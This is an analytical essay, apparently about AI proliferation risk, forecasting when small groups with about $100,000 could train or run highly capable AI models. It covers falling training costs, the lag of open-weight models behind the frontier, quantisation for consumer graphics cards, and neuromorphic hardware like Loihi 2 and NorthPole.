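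The price of reaching the highest science scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, but the price of reaching the lowest scores fell by a factor of only 1.7. A newly reached ability seems to get cheaper very quickly at first and more slowly later, though 18 months of price data is too little to show how long the fast phase lasts.

Byrnes accepts that running costs fall by a factor of 3 each year and attributes most of this to distillation, in which companies train small models on the outputs of the largest ones. The small models improve as the large ones do. If he is right, a group with a leaked human-level system should not expect its running cost to fall threefold every year. The system's weights would stay the same size, so only improvements in hardware and in the software that runs them would reduce the cost. To get the rest of the reduction, somebody would have to train a smaller system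 that could do the same work.

### Whether small training runs get the gains

All of these estimates assume that an improvement saves the same share of computing in a small run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues tested this assumption for their 2024 estimate and found that scale had a negligible effect. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to test it and dispute it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

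They trained small language models using transformers and LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced after 2017. They also switched off newer transformer features, one at a time and together, to measure their effects. At the smallest scale, all the changes they tested reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. Including published estimates for changes they didn't test, such as better data, raises the total for 2012 to 2023 to about 76, compared with 22,000 in the 2024 estimate.

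The transformer explains most of the difference, because its lead over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. It needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy standard of text prediction and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 training budgets, where switching to transformers reduces the computing needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data, which developers adopted in 2022, contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give about 3,400, which is much closer to 22,000 than 76 is.

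The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation depends on the curves holding over another five orders of magnitude. Better tuning of the LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. Ho gives the result considerable weight but doesn't think it explains everything, since models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new algorithms have helped large developers more than small ones. But a group with $100,000 can still get most of the past gains. At current rental prices, that sum buys several times 10²² FLOP, which is more than Gundlach and colleagues' figure for 2023 and enough for the group's own run to get most of the transformer's advantage.

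Developers can gain from switching to transformers only once. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger transformers of one design and invents nothing new. The developer's efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 when compared with a plain transformer. Companies already train their leading models as transformers, so a group that wants to repeat such a run more cheaply needs savings over the transformer. A trend that starts from the methods of 2012 may include savings the companies have already used.

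*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the dependence on scale in two formulas. Researchers usually assume

ability = A × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the training computing. A better A then helps everyone in the same proportion. In an extreme version of scale dependence,

ability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A rises from 10 to 1,000. The ability of a company with T = 1,000 rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000. A small group with T = 10 stays at 100, because it lacks the computing power to use the better algorithms.

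But the same work suggests that past progress may have depended on scale only because companies were building ever larger models and developed algorithms to suit them. If so, people working on small budgets might find savings that the companies had no interest in. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the dependence on scale as only weak evidence against projecting past progress into the future.

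Byrnes reaches a low estimate by adding up the known improvements. Apart from the transformer and the correction of 2022, he thinks better learning algorithms have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts better data separately, along with engineering that makes fuller use of the chips. Engineering gains can be large at first, but they are limited by the chip's maximum speed. Later gains can be small. One entry in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gained 9% by updating a software library. Byrnes says he wrote the post quickly and has no experience training language models.

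Byrnes checks his account against a case close to a small group's situation. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has since published nanochat, which trains a model of about the same ability for $73. The price fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5 a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. Byrnes suggests that the 600 might come from multiplying 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for better data. These four factors are guesses, but the two prices come from actual training runs that an individual can afford. However, GPT-2 was an early model and probably left more room for improvement than a 2025 model does.

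### Years until a run is affordable

Karpathy's $73 paid for three hours on eight H100s, or about $3 an hour for each chip. At that price, $100,000 buys about 7 × 10²² FLOP, somewhat less than the earlier figure of 10²³. Grok 4's training took about 7,000 times as much. The wait until the same ability costs $100,000 is then

years = ln(7,000) / ln(yearly factor)

The table combines each algorithmic estimate with Epoch AI's hardware factor of 1.49. The nanochat figure already includes hardware.

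| Source of the algorithmic estimate | Yearly factor with hardware | Years |
|---|---|---|
| None, hardware only | 1.5 | 22 |
| Byrnes, learning algorithms only | 1.9 | 13 |
| GPT-2 to nanochat | 2.5 | 10 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (3 a year) | 4.5 | 6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (6 a year) | 9 | 4 |
| MIRI, median (16 a year) | 24 | 3 |
| MIRI, weighted average (60 a year) | 89 | 2 |

A rental price of $2 an hour would reduce the gap to about 5,000 but shorten most of the waits by only a few months. The yearly factor matters far more. The two fastest rows apply only to a group that can train on the outputs of stronger models and is content to match their test scores. For a group that trains from scratch, the rows from 2.5 to 4.5 seem more realistic, because the nanochat prices are real and the 2024 estimate, though flawed, doesn't depend on catching up with one inefficient model. Even these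 rows assume that the better methods and data become public.

At a factor of 4.5 a year, the cost halves about every five and a half months. With hardware improvements alone, it halves about every 20 months. The cheaper system in the earlier table of dates needed the cost to halve about every nine months to meet the 2040 deadline, which is almost exactly how fast the cost of GPT-2's ability fell.

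All of this applies only to existing abilities, because the calculation starts from the FLOP of a run that produced the ability, and no run has produced human-level AI. With Grok 4's figure, it estimates when $100,000 will buy Grok 4's abilities. A forecaster also can't use the rate at which known abilities get cheaper to predict how soon a new one will appear. Hernandez and Brown note that their factor of 44 leaves out the advances that first made AlexNet's performance possible. Those advances could be astronomically larger when measured in computing, because older methods might have needed an absurd amount of it to match AlexNet.

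Misjudging how much computing the first human-level system will take to train has a limited effect on a forecast for small groups. If training takes ten times as much computing as expected, their wait grows by about a year and a half with costs falling by a factor of 4.5 each year, or by almost six years if only hardware improves.

Training the first human-level system could easily take much more computing than Grok 4 did. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Five more years at that rate would bring the largest run to about 3,000 times Grok 4's, while $100,000 would buy only about seven times as much computing as now. The run would then use about three million times as much computing as $100,000 could buy, a gap that would take ten years to close at a factor of 4.5 a year. If that run produced the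 first human-level system in 2030, a small group could afford to repeat it in about 2040. But training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, so the run would cost roughly $260 billion, and developers may stop well short of it.

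## How leading abilities reach a single consumer graphics card

A small group doesn't have to repeat a company's training run if somebody publishes a model that is about as capable and small enough to run at home. By one measure, such a model appeared about a year after GPT-4. On LM Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 has a rating of 1,275. Google's Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from June 2024, has a rating of 1,286. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights and Gemma 2 at 27 billion, nearly 70 times fewer.

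### How a model gets small enough

Frontier models usually stay on their owners' servers. Other developers train open-weight models, and they can make a small one more capable by training it for much longer. According to Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models*, recent open-weight models learned from about 20 times as much data per weight as the 2022 formula for balancing size and data recommends. A larger model would reach the same ability with less training, but the developer pays for the extra training only once, and every user gets a smaller model to run.

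Distillation, which trains a model on a larger model's answers, adds to this. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used answers from its much larger model R1 to further train Qwen2.5 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In scores that Epoch AI collected, the original correctly answered 47% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, while the distilled version answered 62% with the same number of weights. By May, DeepSeek had used the same method to reach 61% with a model of 8 billion weights. The distilled models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so part of the gain comes from more computing per question.

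Quantisation then shrinks the finished model by storing each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16. In a simple version, a program divides the weights into small blocks, finds the range of values in each block and rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 levels within that range. The model loses some precision but keeps all its weights. For a model with 40 billion weights, the arithmetic for NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025 with 32 gigabytes of memory, looks like this:

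| Bits per weight | Memory for 40 billion weights | RTX 5090s needed for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80 gigabytes | 3 |
| 8 | 40 gigabytes | 2 |
| 4 | 20 gigabytes | 1 |

In practice, a 4-bit weight takes about 0.54 bytes because the file also records the range of each block, so the weights take up 21.6 gigabytes. The card also stores intermediate results for every token the model has read or written, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Epoch AI allows about 7 gigabytes for this store, called the KV cache, for 8,000 tokens, and another 2 gigabytes for the software. The total is about 31 gigabytes, so a model of this size only just fits.

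Quantisation also makes the model faster, because the card has fewer bytes to fetch for each token. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) puts the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth at up to 1.8 terabytes a second, enough to read 21.6 gigabytes about 83 times a second. At 16 bits per weight, the same bandwidth would allow about 22 tokens a second. Real speeds are lower. Intelligibberish's *Open Weight LLM Showdown Week 16* (2026), a hobbyist review, gives 30 to 40 tokens a second for a 4-bit Qwen 3.6 27B on the older RTX 4090, which is faster than most people read but about half of what that card's bandwidth would allow.

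### The lag on one card

In August 2025, Epoch AI published an estimate of how long the best models that fit on one gaming card take to match the best models of any kind. Assuming 4-bit weights, it set a size limit of 28 billion weights for the period when the RTX 4090 was NVIDIA's top gaming card and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It used two public rankings to find the strongest open-weight models below the limit and collected their scores, preferring independent tests to the developers' own. It fitted one straight line to the best scores of these models over time and another to the best scores of frontier models. The estimated lag is the average distance between the two lines.

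| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | several benchmarks combined | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | people's votes between two answers | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% in July 2025. The three shorter lags are not independent evidence, because the index includes the other two tests.

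Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits this, since developers can prepare a model for a known style of test question but have less control over what visitors to a website will ask. The lags probably also leave out any quality lost in quantisation, because the study used published test scores and didn't run the 4-bit copies on a gaming card.

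On LM Arena, models that fit on one consumer graphics card gained 125 points a year, while frontier models gained 80. These rates can't both continue indefinitely. They would put the small models ahead of the frontier in about two years, but any small model that took the lead would itself be the frontier.

Better models have done more for local use than better chips have. Hazy Research's *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025) measured how much accuracy a local machine delivers per watt of power. That ratio rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

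Epoch AI lists no later study of single cards, but its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, allows a rough check for 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, scores 144.9. Epoch AI lists it as the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, and a model of that size fits on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits. The first frontier model to score about as high was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 144.6 in March 2025. The lag is therefore 11 months, near the long end of the 2025 range. One model is weak evidence, and the 90% interval for Qwen's score runs from 141 to 151, so the true lag could easily be several months shorter or longer.

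### Open-weight models of any size

Many of the strongest open-weight models are sparse, meaning they consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Intelligibberish describes a model with a trillion weights that uses 32 billion at a time. This saves arithmetic and bandwidth but not memory, because the next token may need different experts. At 4 bits, the whole model takes up about 540 gigabytes, or the memory of 17 RTX 5090s. At the $2,500 a card that Epoch AI gave in 2025, the cards would cost about $42,500, plus the computers to hold them. That is far more than a gaming PC costs but within the $100,000 limit for modest hardware, so a small group with that budget can keep up with the strongest open models, including those too large for one card.

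The best open-weight models are closer to the leaders. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the leading model had not been clearly better. The gap averaged four months, or eight points on the Capabilities Index. It averaged six months under a stricter test, which requires the open model's score to exceed the older leader's. The study's October 2025 version found a gap of three months and about seven points.

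Both figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't practise on, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Part of that difference may arise because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and some of these hosts serve degraded copies.

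A short average time lag can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared scores on the Artificial Analysis index on 17 June 2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had 60. The lag is measured back to the last leader that GLM-5.2 had caught, so it doesn't show how long the next nine points will take.

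Cyberattacks are one field where governments test this gap themselves. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks such as finding a vulnerability in a program. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks that the model has to attack without help. One of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro lagged by five months on the short tasks, but on that network it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier in this field. AISI treats the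 networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

AISI also cautions that its result doesn't predict when open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Later tests suggest a wider gap. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint British and American evaluation, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the American leaders. The article names distillation as a possible reason for the gap. A model trained on a larger model's outputs can copy only what those outputs contain, and companies try to stop their models from showing how to attack computers. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the successor to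 GLM-5.2, lagged by six to seven months in cyber capability.

### A forecast for 2029

Pateder's *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* extends these trends to ordinary laptops. In June 2026 he predicted that by early 2029 a model at the level of Claude Fable 5 would run on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory. He measures ability with the Artificial Analysis index, assumes that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months on benchmarks, and assumes that laptops don't improve. The 2029 date is for equal benchmark scores. He expects equal performance in real use to take another six to 12 months, arriving between the middle of 2029 and early 2030.

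His date looks reasonable given progress on larger laptops. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory, the most Apple offered throughout the period. The best model's index score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, partly because someone compressed a large sparse model to about two bits per weight. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but nothing shows that a model scoring 40 is twice as intelligent as one scoring 20. The score rose by about 18 points a year, and at that pace the same laptop would reach Fable 5's score of 60 in early 2027.

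Pateder's 16-gigabyte device has an eighth of that memory. To meet his date, developers would have to shrink a model of fixed ability eightfold in about two years, halving its size every eight months. They have recently shrunk models faster than that. In a 2026 talk that AI Engineer transcribed, Osman claimed that a Qwen model with 27 billion weights beat Llama 3, which has 405 billion, a year and a half after Llama 3 came out. That is a 15-fold reduction, or a halving about every five months. He also forecast that a future model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on a 32-gigabyte card within about 18 months, which he considers conservative (AI Engineer, 2026). His forecast implies a lag of about 20 months behind GPT-5.4, well above the six to 12 months that Epoch AI measured.

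The shrinking could slow down, however. An operating system and the KV cache might leave 10 of the 16 gigabytes for weights, enough for about 18 billion of them at 4 bits. A model can learn to reason better without getting bigger, but every extra fact needs space. Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain also stores 10 gigabytes in total, though he later called that estimate shaky. A small model can look up missing facts online, but Fable 5 can do that too, so a laptop model might match its index score and still know much less. Pateder himself says nobody knows exactly how an index score translates into ability at real work. Fable 5 isn't human-level by the definition used here, so Pateder's date, even if right, isn't a date for human-level AI on a laptop.

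### Wider access and a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of falling training costs. The access effect increases the number of people who can train a model of a given ability. The performance effect raises the ability each of them can get for the same money. The companies that spend the most benefit too. They can use the savings to train even better models, so they tend to discover new abilities first and can stay ahead while older abilities spread.

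In the formula that Ho and colleagues used in their benchmark study, better methods and data raise everybody's ability by the same number of points. A company with 5,000 times the computing power of a small group therefore keeps the same lead, even though the small group eventually passes every fixed level of ability.

The performance effect is reassuring if the danger is that a small group will outdo the leading companies, but much less so if, as Byrnes argues, the danger depends on a system's absolute capability. Human-level AI is a fixed level of capability, so a small group can reach it even while a company has something far better. The leaders' head start then gives everyone else time to prepare, as AISI concludes for cyber defence.

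Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) goes further than its evidence supports when it concludes that any frontier ability will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. The study measured performance on exam questions, short conversations and an index of benchmarks, and the longest of the four lags it found is already more than a year.

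### Long tasks and unpublished weights

A single card has the most trouble with long tasks. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attack on a simulated network, which an RTX 4090 writing 35 tokens a second would take 33 days to produce. The real time would probably be much shorter, because an agent (a model that works through a task step by step with tools) reads more tokens than it writes, and a card can read many tokens at once. Anyone with a little money can avoid the problem by renting computing power, since AISI estimates that a full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

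Long tasks also fill the memory. Epoch AI calculates that the KV cache grows to about 16 gigabytes at 20,000 tokens, an average answer length for some reasoning models in 2025. That would leave room on an RTX 5090 for about 25 billion weights instead of 40 billion. At the same rate, the cache would take up about 80 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens. Newer designs need much less, but reasoning models' answers were getting five times longer each year, far faster than gaming cards gain memory. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks came only from models that cost more to run. If human-level AI first appears as a system that thinks at great length, someone who downloads it may lack the computing power to use it as its developer does.

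The route also depends on a large training run by someone else. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, one of the leading open-weight models of early 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly 60 times what $100,000 buys. The smaller Qwen2.5-14B fits easily on a gaming card, but Alibaba still used 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, 16 times what the same budget buys.

Developers also have to keep publishing model weights. They can't take back weights that people have already copied, but they can withhold the next model. Alibaba and Meta both built their reputations in AI partly on open weights, yet Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through the companies' servers. A company that trained a human-level system would have stronger commercial reasons to withhold it, and its government might forbid publication. Small groups would then have to wait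 for a leak, a theft or a less cautious developer, and the lags of the past three years can't be used to estimate how long that would take.

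## How neuromorphic chips work and what they would change

A graphics card that runs a model for one person spends most of its time waiting for memory. Jacob Cannell, quoted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, estimates that a graphics chip from 2022 could do up to 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes from memory, a ratio of about 1,000 operations per byte. He says the ratio was close to one for much of the history of ordinary processors.

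Manufacturers keep memory and arithmetic on separate chips because specialised memory chips are much cheaper per byte. Cannell expects neuromorphic chips to reverse this separation. They divide the memory into small pieces and put each piece beside the circuits that use it, which brings the ratio back to about one. The brain goes further, since a synapse both stores a value and applies it. A small group that bought such chips would no longer pay for idle arithmetic units but would have to give up cheap memory.

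### Inside a neuromorphic core

Loihi 2, a research chip that Intel announced in 2021, has 120 small processors called neuro-cores. Each has its own memory and can simulate up to 8,192 neurons, so the whole chip can simulate about a million. In a spiking neural network, these neurons communicate by brief pulses, as brain cells do.

The usual model of such a neuron is called leaky integrate-and-fire. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give one version of it:

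v(t+1) = λ × v(t) − θ × s(t) + x(t+1)

s(t) = 1 if v(t) ≥ θ, otherwise 0

Here v is the neuron's voltage, x is the input that arrives in a time step, and s records whether the neuron fires. The factor λ is less than one, so the voltage leaks away when no input arrives. When the voltage reaches the threshold θ, the neuron sends a spike and its voltage drops by θ.

Suppose λ is 0.9, θ is 1 and the neuron receives 0.4 in every step. Its voltage rises to 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.08, and the neuron fires. In the next step, the voltage starts again from 0.38. With an input of only 0.05 per step, the voltage would level off at 0.5 and the neuron would never fire.

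This design saves work in two ways. The receiving core only adds the connection's weight to the voltage, without multiplying. And if a neuron doesn't fire, the cores it connects to do no work for it. When 100 of 1,000 inputs fire, the core does 100 additions, where a graphics card would normally do 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions.

The chip still uses some power when no spikes arrive, because transistors leak current and the cores have to stay synchronized. Loihi 2's neurons can send numbers of up to 32 bits as well as simple pulses, and the chip transmits only the nonzero numbers, so it can also run networks that don't spike. SpiNNaker2, a chip from Dresden and Manchester, is another design for spiking networks. It simulates the neurons in software on many small general-purpose processors.

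### Memory beside arithmetic, without spikes

IBM's NorthPole doesn't use spikes, but each of its 256 cores has its own memory. The cores do ordinary arithmetic on short whole numbers, and the chip only runs networks trained elsewhere. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 NorthPole cards for running language models. All the weights stay on the chips. Each card passes only a short list of numbers to the next, so the cards can work together over the ordinary connections inside a server.

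A NorthPole chip reads its memory at 13 terabytes a second, 13 times as fast as an RTX 4090. But it has only 192 megabytes available for weights and intermediate results.

| | RTX 4090 | NorthPole card |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the model | 24 gigabytes | 0.19 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 1 terabyte a second | 13 terabytes a second |
| Times it can read its full memory each second | 42 | 68,000 |
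| Power | 450 watts | under 55 watts |

Byrnes thinks that reading everything a mind knows 100 times a second is very likely enough for human-speed thought. The RTX 4090 falls a little short of that rate when its memory is full, while NorthPole can read its own full memory almost 700 times as fast as that. A mind that took up 100 gigabytes, his revised upper limit, would need 10 terabytes a second of bandwidth. One NorthPole card has that much, but storing the mind would take about 520 of them. A small group would be better off with a chip that has a lot of cheap memory and a few times the bandwidth of a gaming card.

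### How large a brain-sized machine would be

In April 2024, Intel presented Hala Point, which it called the world's largest neuromorphic system. It contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven, supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel compares its neuron count to that of an owl's brain.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Matching that number takes

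86 billion / 1.15 billion ≈ 75 Hala Points, or 195 kilowatts

The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes The Neuromorphic AI Envelope With Hala Point “Supercomputer”* does a similar calculation with 100 billion neurons and gets 226 kilowatts, more than 11,000 times the brain's 20 watts. It calculates that the chips would match the brain's power use in 27 years if the energy used per neuron halved every two years.

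Counting neurons makes the gap look smaller than it is. Hala Point has about 111 synapses for each neuron, while a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses has more than 1,000. Matching the synapses takes

10¹⁴ / (1.28 × 10¹¹) ≈ 780 Hala Points, or 2 megawatts

That is 100,000 times the brain's power, and at the same rate of improvement the chips would need 33 years to catch up. Progress has also been slowest on synapses. Between the first Loihi chip in 2017 and the second in 2021, the number of neurons per chip grew eightfold, while the number of synapses fell from 128 million to 123 million, according to The Next Platform. Darwin Monkey, a system that China's Zhejiang University announced in 2025, has about two billion neurons but only about 100 billion synapses, so matching the brain's synapse count would take about a thousand such systems.

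The power figures somewhat understate the chips' efficiency. According to Intel, Hala Point can run a spiking network that fills it 20 times faster than a brain would. If a brain-sized group of these machines could match that speed, it would do 20 hours of thinking in an hour. Each mind running at human speed would then need 100 kilowatts, still 5,000 times what the brain uses.

Hala Point is already fast enough to match some estimates of the brain's speed. It can process 380 trillion synapses a second, nearly four times Byrnes's upper limit of 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses a second. DeepSouth, which Western Sydney University announced in December 2023, has a planned rate of 228 trillion synaptic operations a second. Live Science's *Intel unveils largest-ever AI 'neuromorphic computer' that mimics the human brain* reports that DeepSouth's designers consider this equal to the brain's rate.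 These comparisons cover only speed. At its full rate, Hala Point could use each of its synapses about 3,000 times a second, while most synapses in the brain receive a spike less than once a second. A chip can therefore match the brain's activity with far fewer synapses, but it can't store the information that the missing synapses would hold.

How much this matters depends on how much memory a mind needs. If Byrnes is right that a person's knowledge fits into 10 to 100 gigabytes, a system doesn't have to match every synapse in the brain, and the 2 megawatts are irrelevant. If each synapse stores something the system can't do without, the number of machines needed is closer to 780.

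### Language models on Loihi 2

Running the same kind of model on a neuromorphic chip and on a graphics chip is a better test of useful work than comparing chips with an owl's brain. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put a language model with 370 million weights on 24 Loihi 2 chips. An ordinary transformer would have suited the chip badly, so they chose a design in which every weight in the large tables is −1, 0 or 1 times a common factor. The chip can then add and subtract where it would otherwise multiply. The model also keeps a summary of fixed size instead of a growing record of the text, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is.

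Adapting the model took considerable work. It repeatedly adds up the squares of all the values in a layer, which is routine on a graphics card. Each neuron on Loihi 2 can access only its own state, so Abreu and colleagues had to add special neurons that collect the values from all the others. They also replaced a smooth mathematical function with a short table of stored values.

They compared the result with two transformers of similar size on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras.

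| Writing text for one user | Tokens a second | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 370 million weights on Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 0.41 joules |
| 400 million weights on the Jetson | 13 to 15 | 0.7 to 1.2 joules |
| 500 million weights on the Jetson | 13 to 15 | 0.8 to 1.2 joules |
| The same 370-million-weight model on an H100 | about 13 | about 10 joules |

Loihi 2 was nearly three times as fast as the Jetson and used roughly half the energy per token. Its lead over the H100 was much larger, but an H100 is built to serve many users at once, and running a small model for one user leaves most of its capacity unused. When the systems only read a prompt, which lets a chip process many tokens in parallel, the H100 was faster at every prompt length and used less energy than Loihi 2 on long prompts.

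The Jetson comparison favors Loihi 2 a little. The Jetson ran its models with 16-bit weights. Using 4-bit weights would have cut the bytes it fetched for each token to about a quarter, which might have erased Loihi 2's lead in speed if memory was limiting the Jetson. Abreu and colleagues also left out the layers that translate between tokens and the model's internal numbers. Adding those layers would take seven more chips, though the researchers expect little effect on speed.

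The model is weak. It averaged 39.6% on six language tests, compared with 41.1% for a transformer of the same size and 51.1% for Alibaba's 500-million-weight model. Some of these tests offer only two answers, so random guessing would score almost as well as the model.

Abreu and colleagues first measured a single block of the model on one chip and calculated that the whole model would use 0.059 joules per token. When they ran all 24 blocks on 24 chips and measured the power directly, the model used 0.405 joules per token, nearly seven times the estimate. Only one chip works at a time when the model generates text, because each block has to wait for the one before it, and the first block can't start on the next token until the last has finished the current one. The other 23 chips are idle but still draw power. Abreu and colleagues expect further improvements to bring the measured figure closer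 to the estimate.

Each of the 24 chips held at most 15 million weights, while Intel's figures for Hala Point imply room for 111 million synapses per chip. A model with 40 billion weights, which fits on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits, would take about 360 chips at Intel's density and at least 2,600 at the density in this test. The test's layout was a first attempt and could probably be tighter. But even at Intel's density, replacing one gaming card would take nearly a third of the chips in a Hala Point.

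### Language models on NorthPole

DeBole and colleagues ran a much more capable model, IBM's Granite 3.3 with 8 billion weights. Each of its 40 layers takes two NorthPole cards and the output layer takes four, for a total of 84 cards in six servers. Together the cards have about 16 gigabytes of memory for the model, less than one RTX 4090 has.

The system serves 28 people at once and gives each a new token every 2.8 milliseconds, or about 360 a second. It draws 10 kilowatts and writes over 10,000 tokens a second in total, so each token takes about one joule. DeBole and colleagues didn't measure a graphics card for comparison, but a card's memory bandwidth gives a rough limit on its speed, because it has to read the whole model to write each token for a single user. At 4 bits the model takes up about 4.3 gigabytes, which an RTX 4090 can read about 230 times a second. For one user, 84 NorthPole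 cards are therefore at least one and a half times as fast as one gaming card, and probably about three times as fast, since real cards reach only about half of that limit.

The energy per token is very low with 28 users, but with only one, most of the cards would be idle, as in the Loihi 2 test. The six servers draw 3.7 kilowatts even when idle, so serving one user at 360 tokens a second would take at least 10 joules per token.

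Dividing a model's number of weights by the energy used per token gives the number of weights the system can apply per joule, which allows comparison between models of different sizes. The RTX 4090 row assumes that the card writes 35 tokens a second with a 27-billion-weight model, the speed Intelligibberish reported, and draws its full 450 watts.

| System | Users | Weights applied per joule |
|---|---|---|
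| Loihi 2, 370 million weights | 1 | 0.9 billion |
| Jetson, 500 million weights | 1 | 0.6 billion |
| NorthPole, 8 billion weights | 1 | 0.8 billion at most |
| RTX 4090, 27 billion weights | 1 | 2 billion |
| NorthPole, 8 billion weights | 28 | 8 billion |

The comparison is rough, because a larger model spreads a machine's fixed power over more weights, which favours the gaming card, and the card's figure leaves out the rest of the PC. Still, nothing here suggests that the neuromorphic systems of 2025 would reduce the electricity bill of one person running a large model at home. NorthPole's advantage appears when enough people share it to keep its cards busy, as at a company rather than in a hobbyist's home.

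Larger models would need even more cards. DeBole and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights would need 440 NorthPole cards in two racks. Three RTX 4090s have enough memory to hold its weights at 4 bits each.

### How much depends on zeros

Intel's best-known figure for Hala Point is 15 trillion operations a second per watt, ten times the peak of an RTX 4090. According to a footnote to the announcement, Intel measured this by feeding random noise to a simple network with nine out of ten connections removed and only a tenth of its neurons active at a time.

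With a tenth of the connections and a tenth of the activity, the machine has to do only one operation in a hundred. Intel credits the whole system with up to 20 quadrillion operations a second, but it can process only 380 trillion synapses in that time, so Intel's figure must include operations the system skips. Counting them is fair if a graphics card would have to do them all to get the same answer, but misleading for a network with few zeros.

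On a network with no zeros, Hala Point does at most 380 trillion multiplications and as many additions a second, or about 0.3 trillion operations per joule. An RTX 4090 gaming card can do about 1.5 trillion per joule at its fastest low-precision speed, but only when it can use each weight many times after fetching it. With one user and one-byte weights, the card can apply about a trillion weights a second, or 2 billion per joule, while Hala Point could apply about 150 billion per joule. On paper, Hala Point is therefore about a fifth as energy-efficient as the card for a dense network with many users, but about 65 times as efficient for one with a single user.

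The Loihi 2 test fell far short of that 65-fold advantage because the network's layers had to run one at a time. A network whose parts all work at the same time, as they do in the brain, would make much better use of the chip. Nobody has yet shown that such a network can do what a good language model does.

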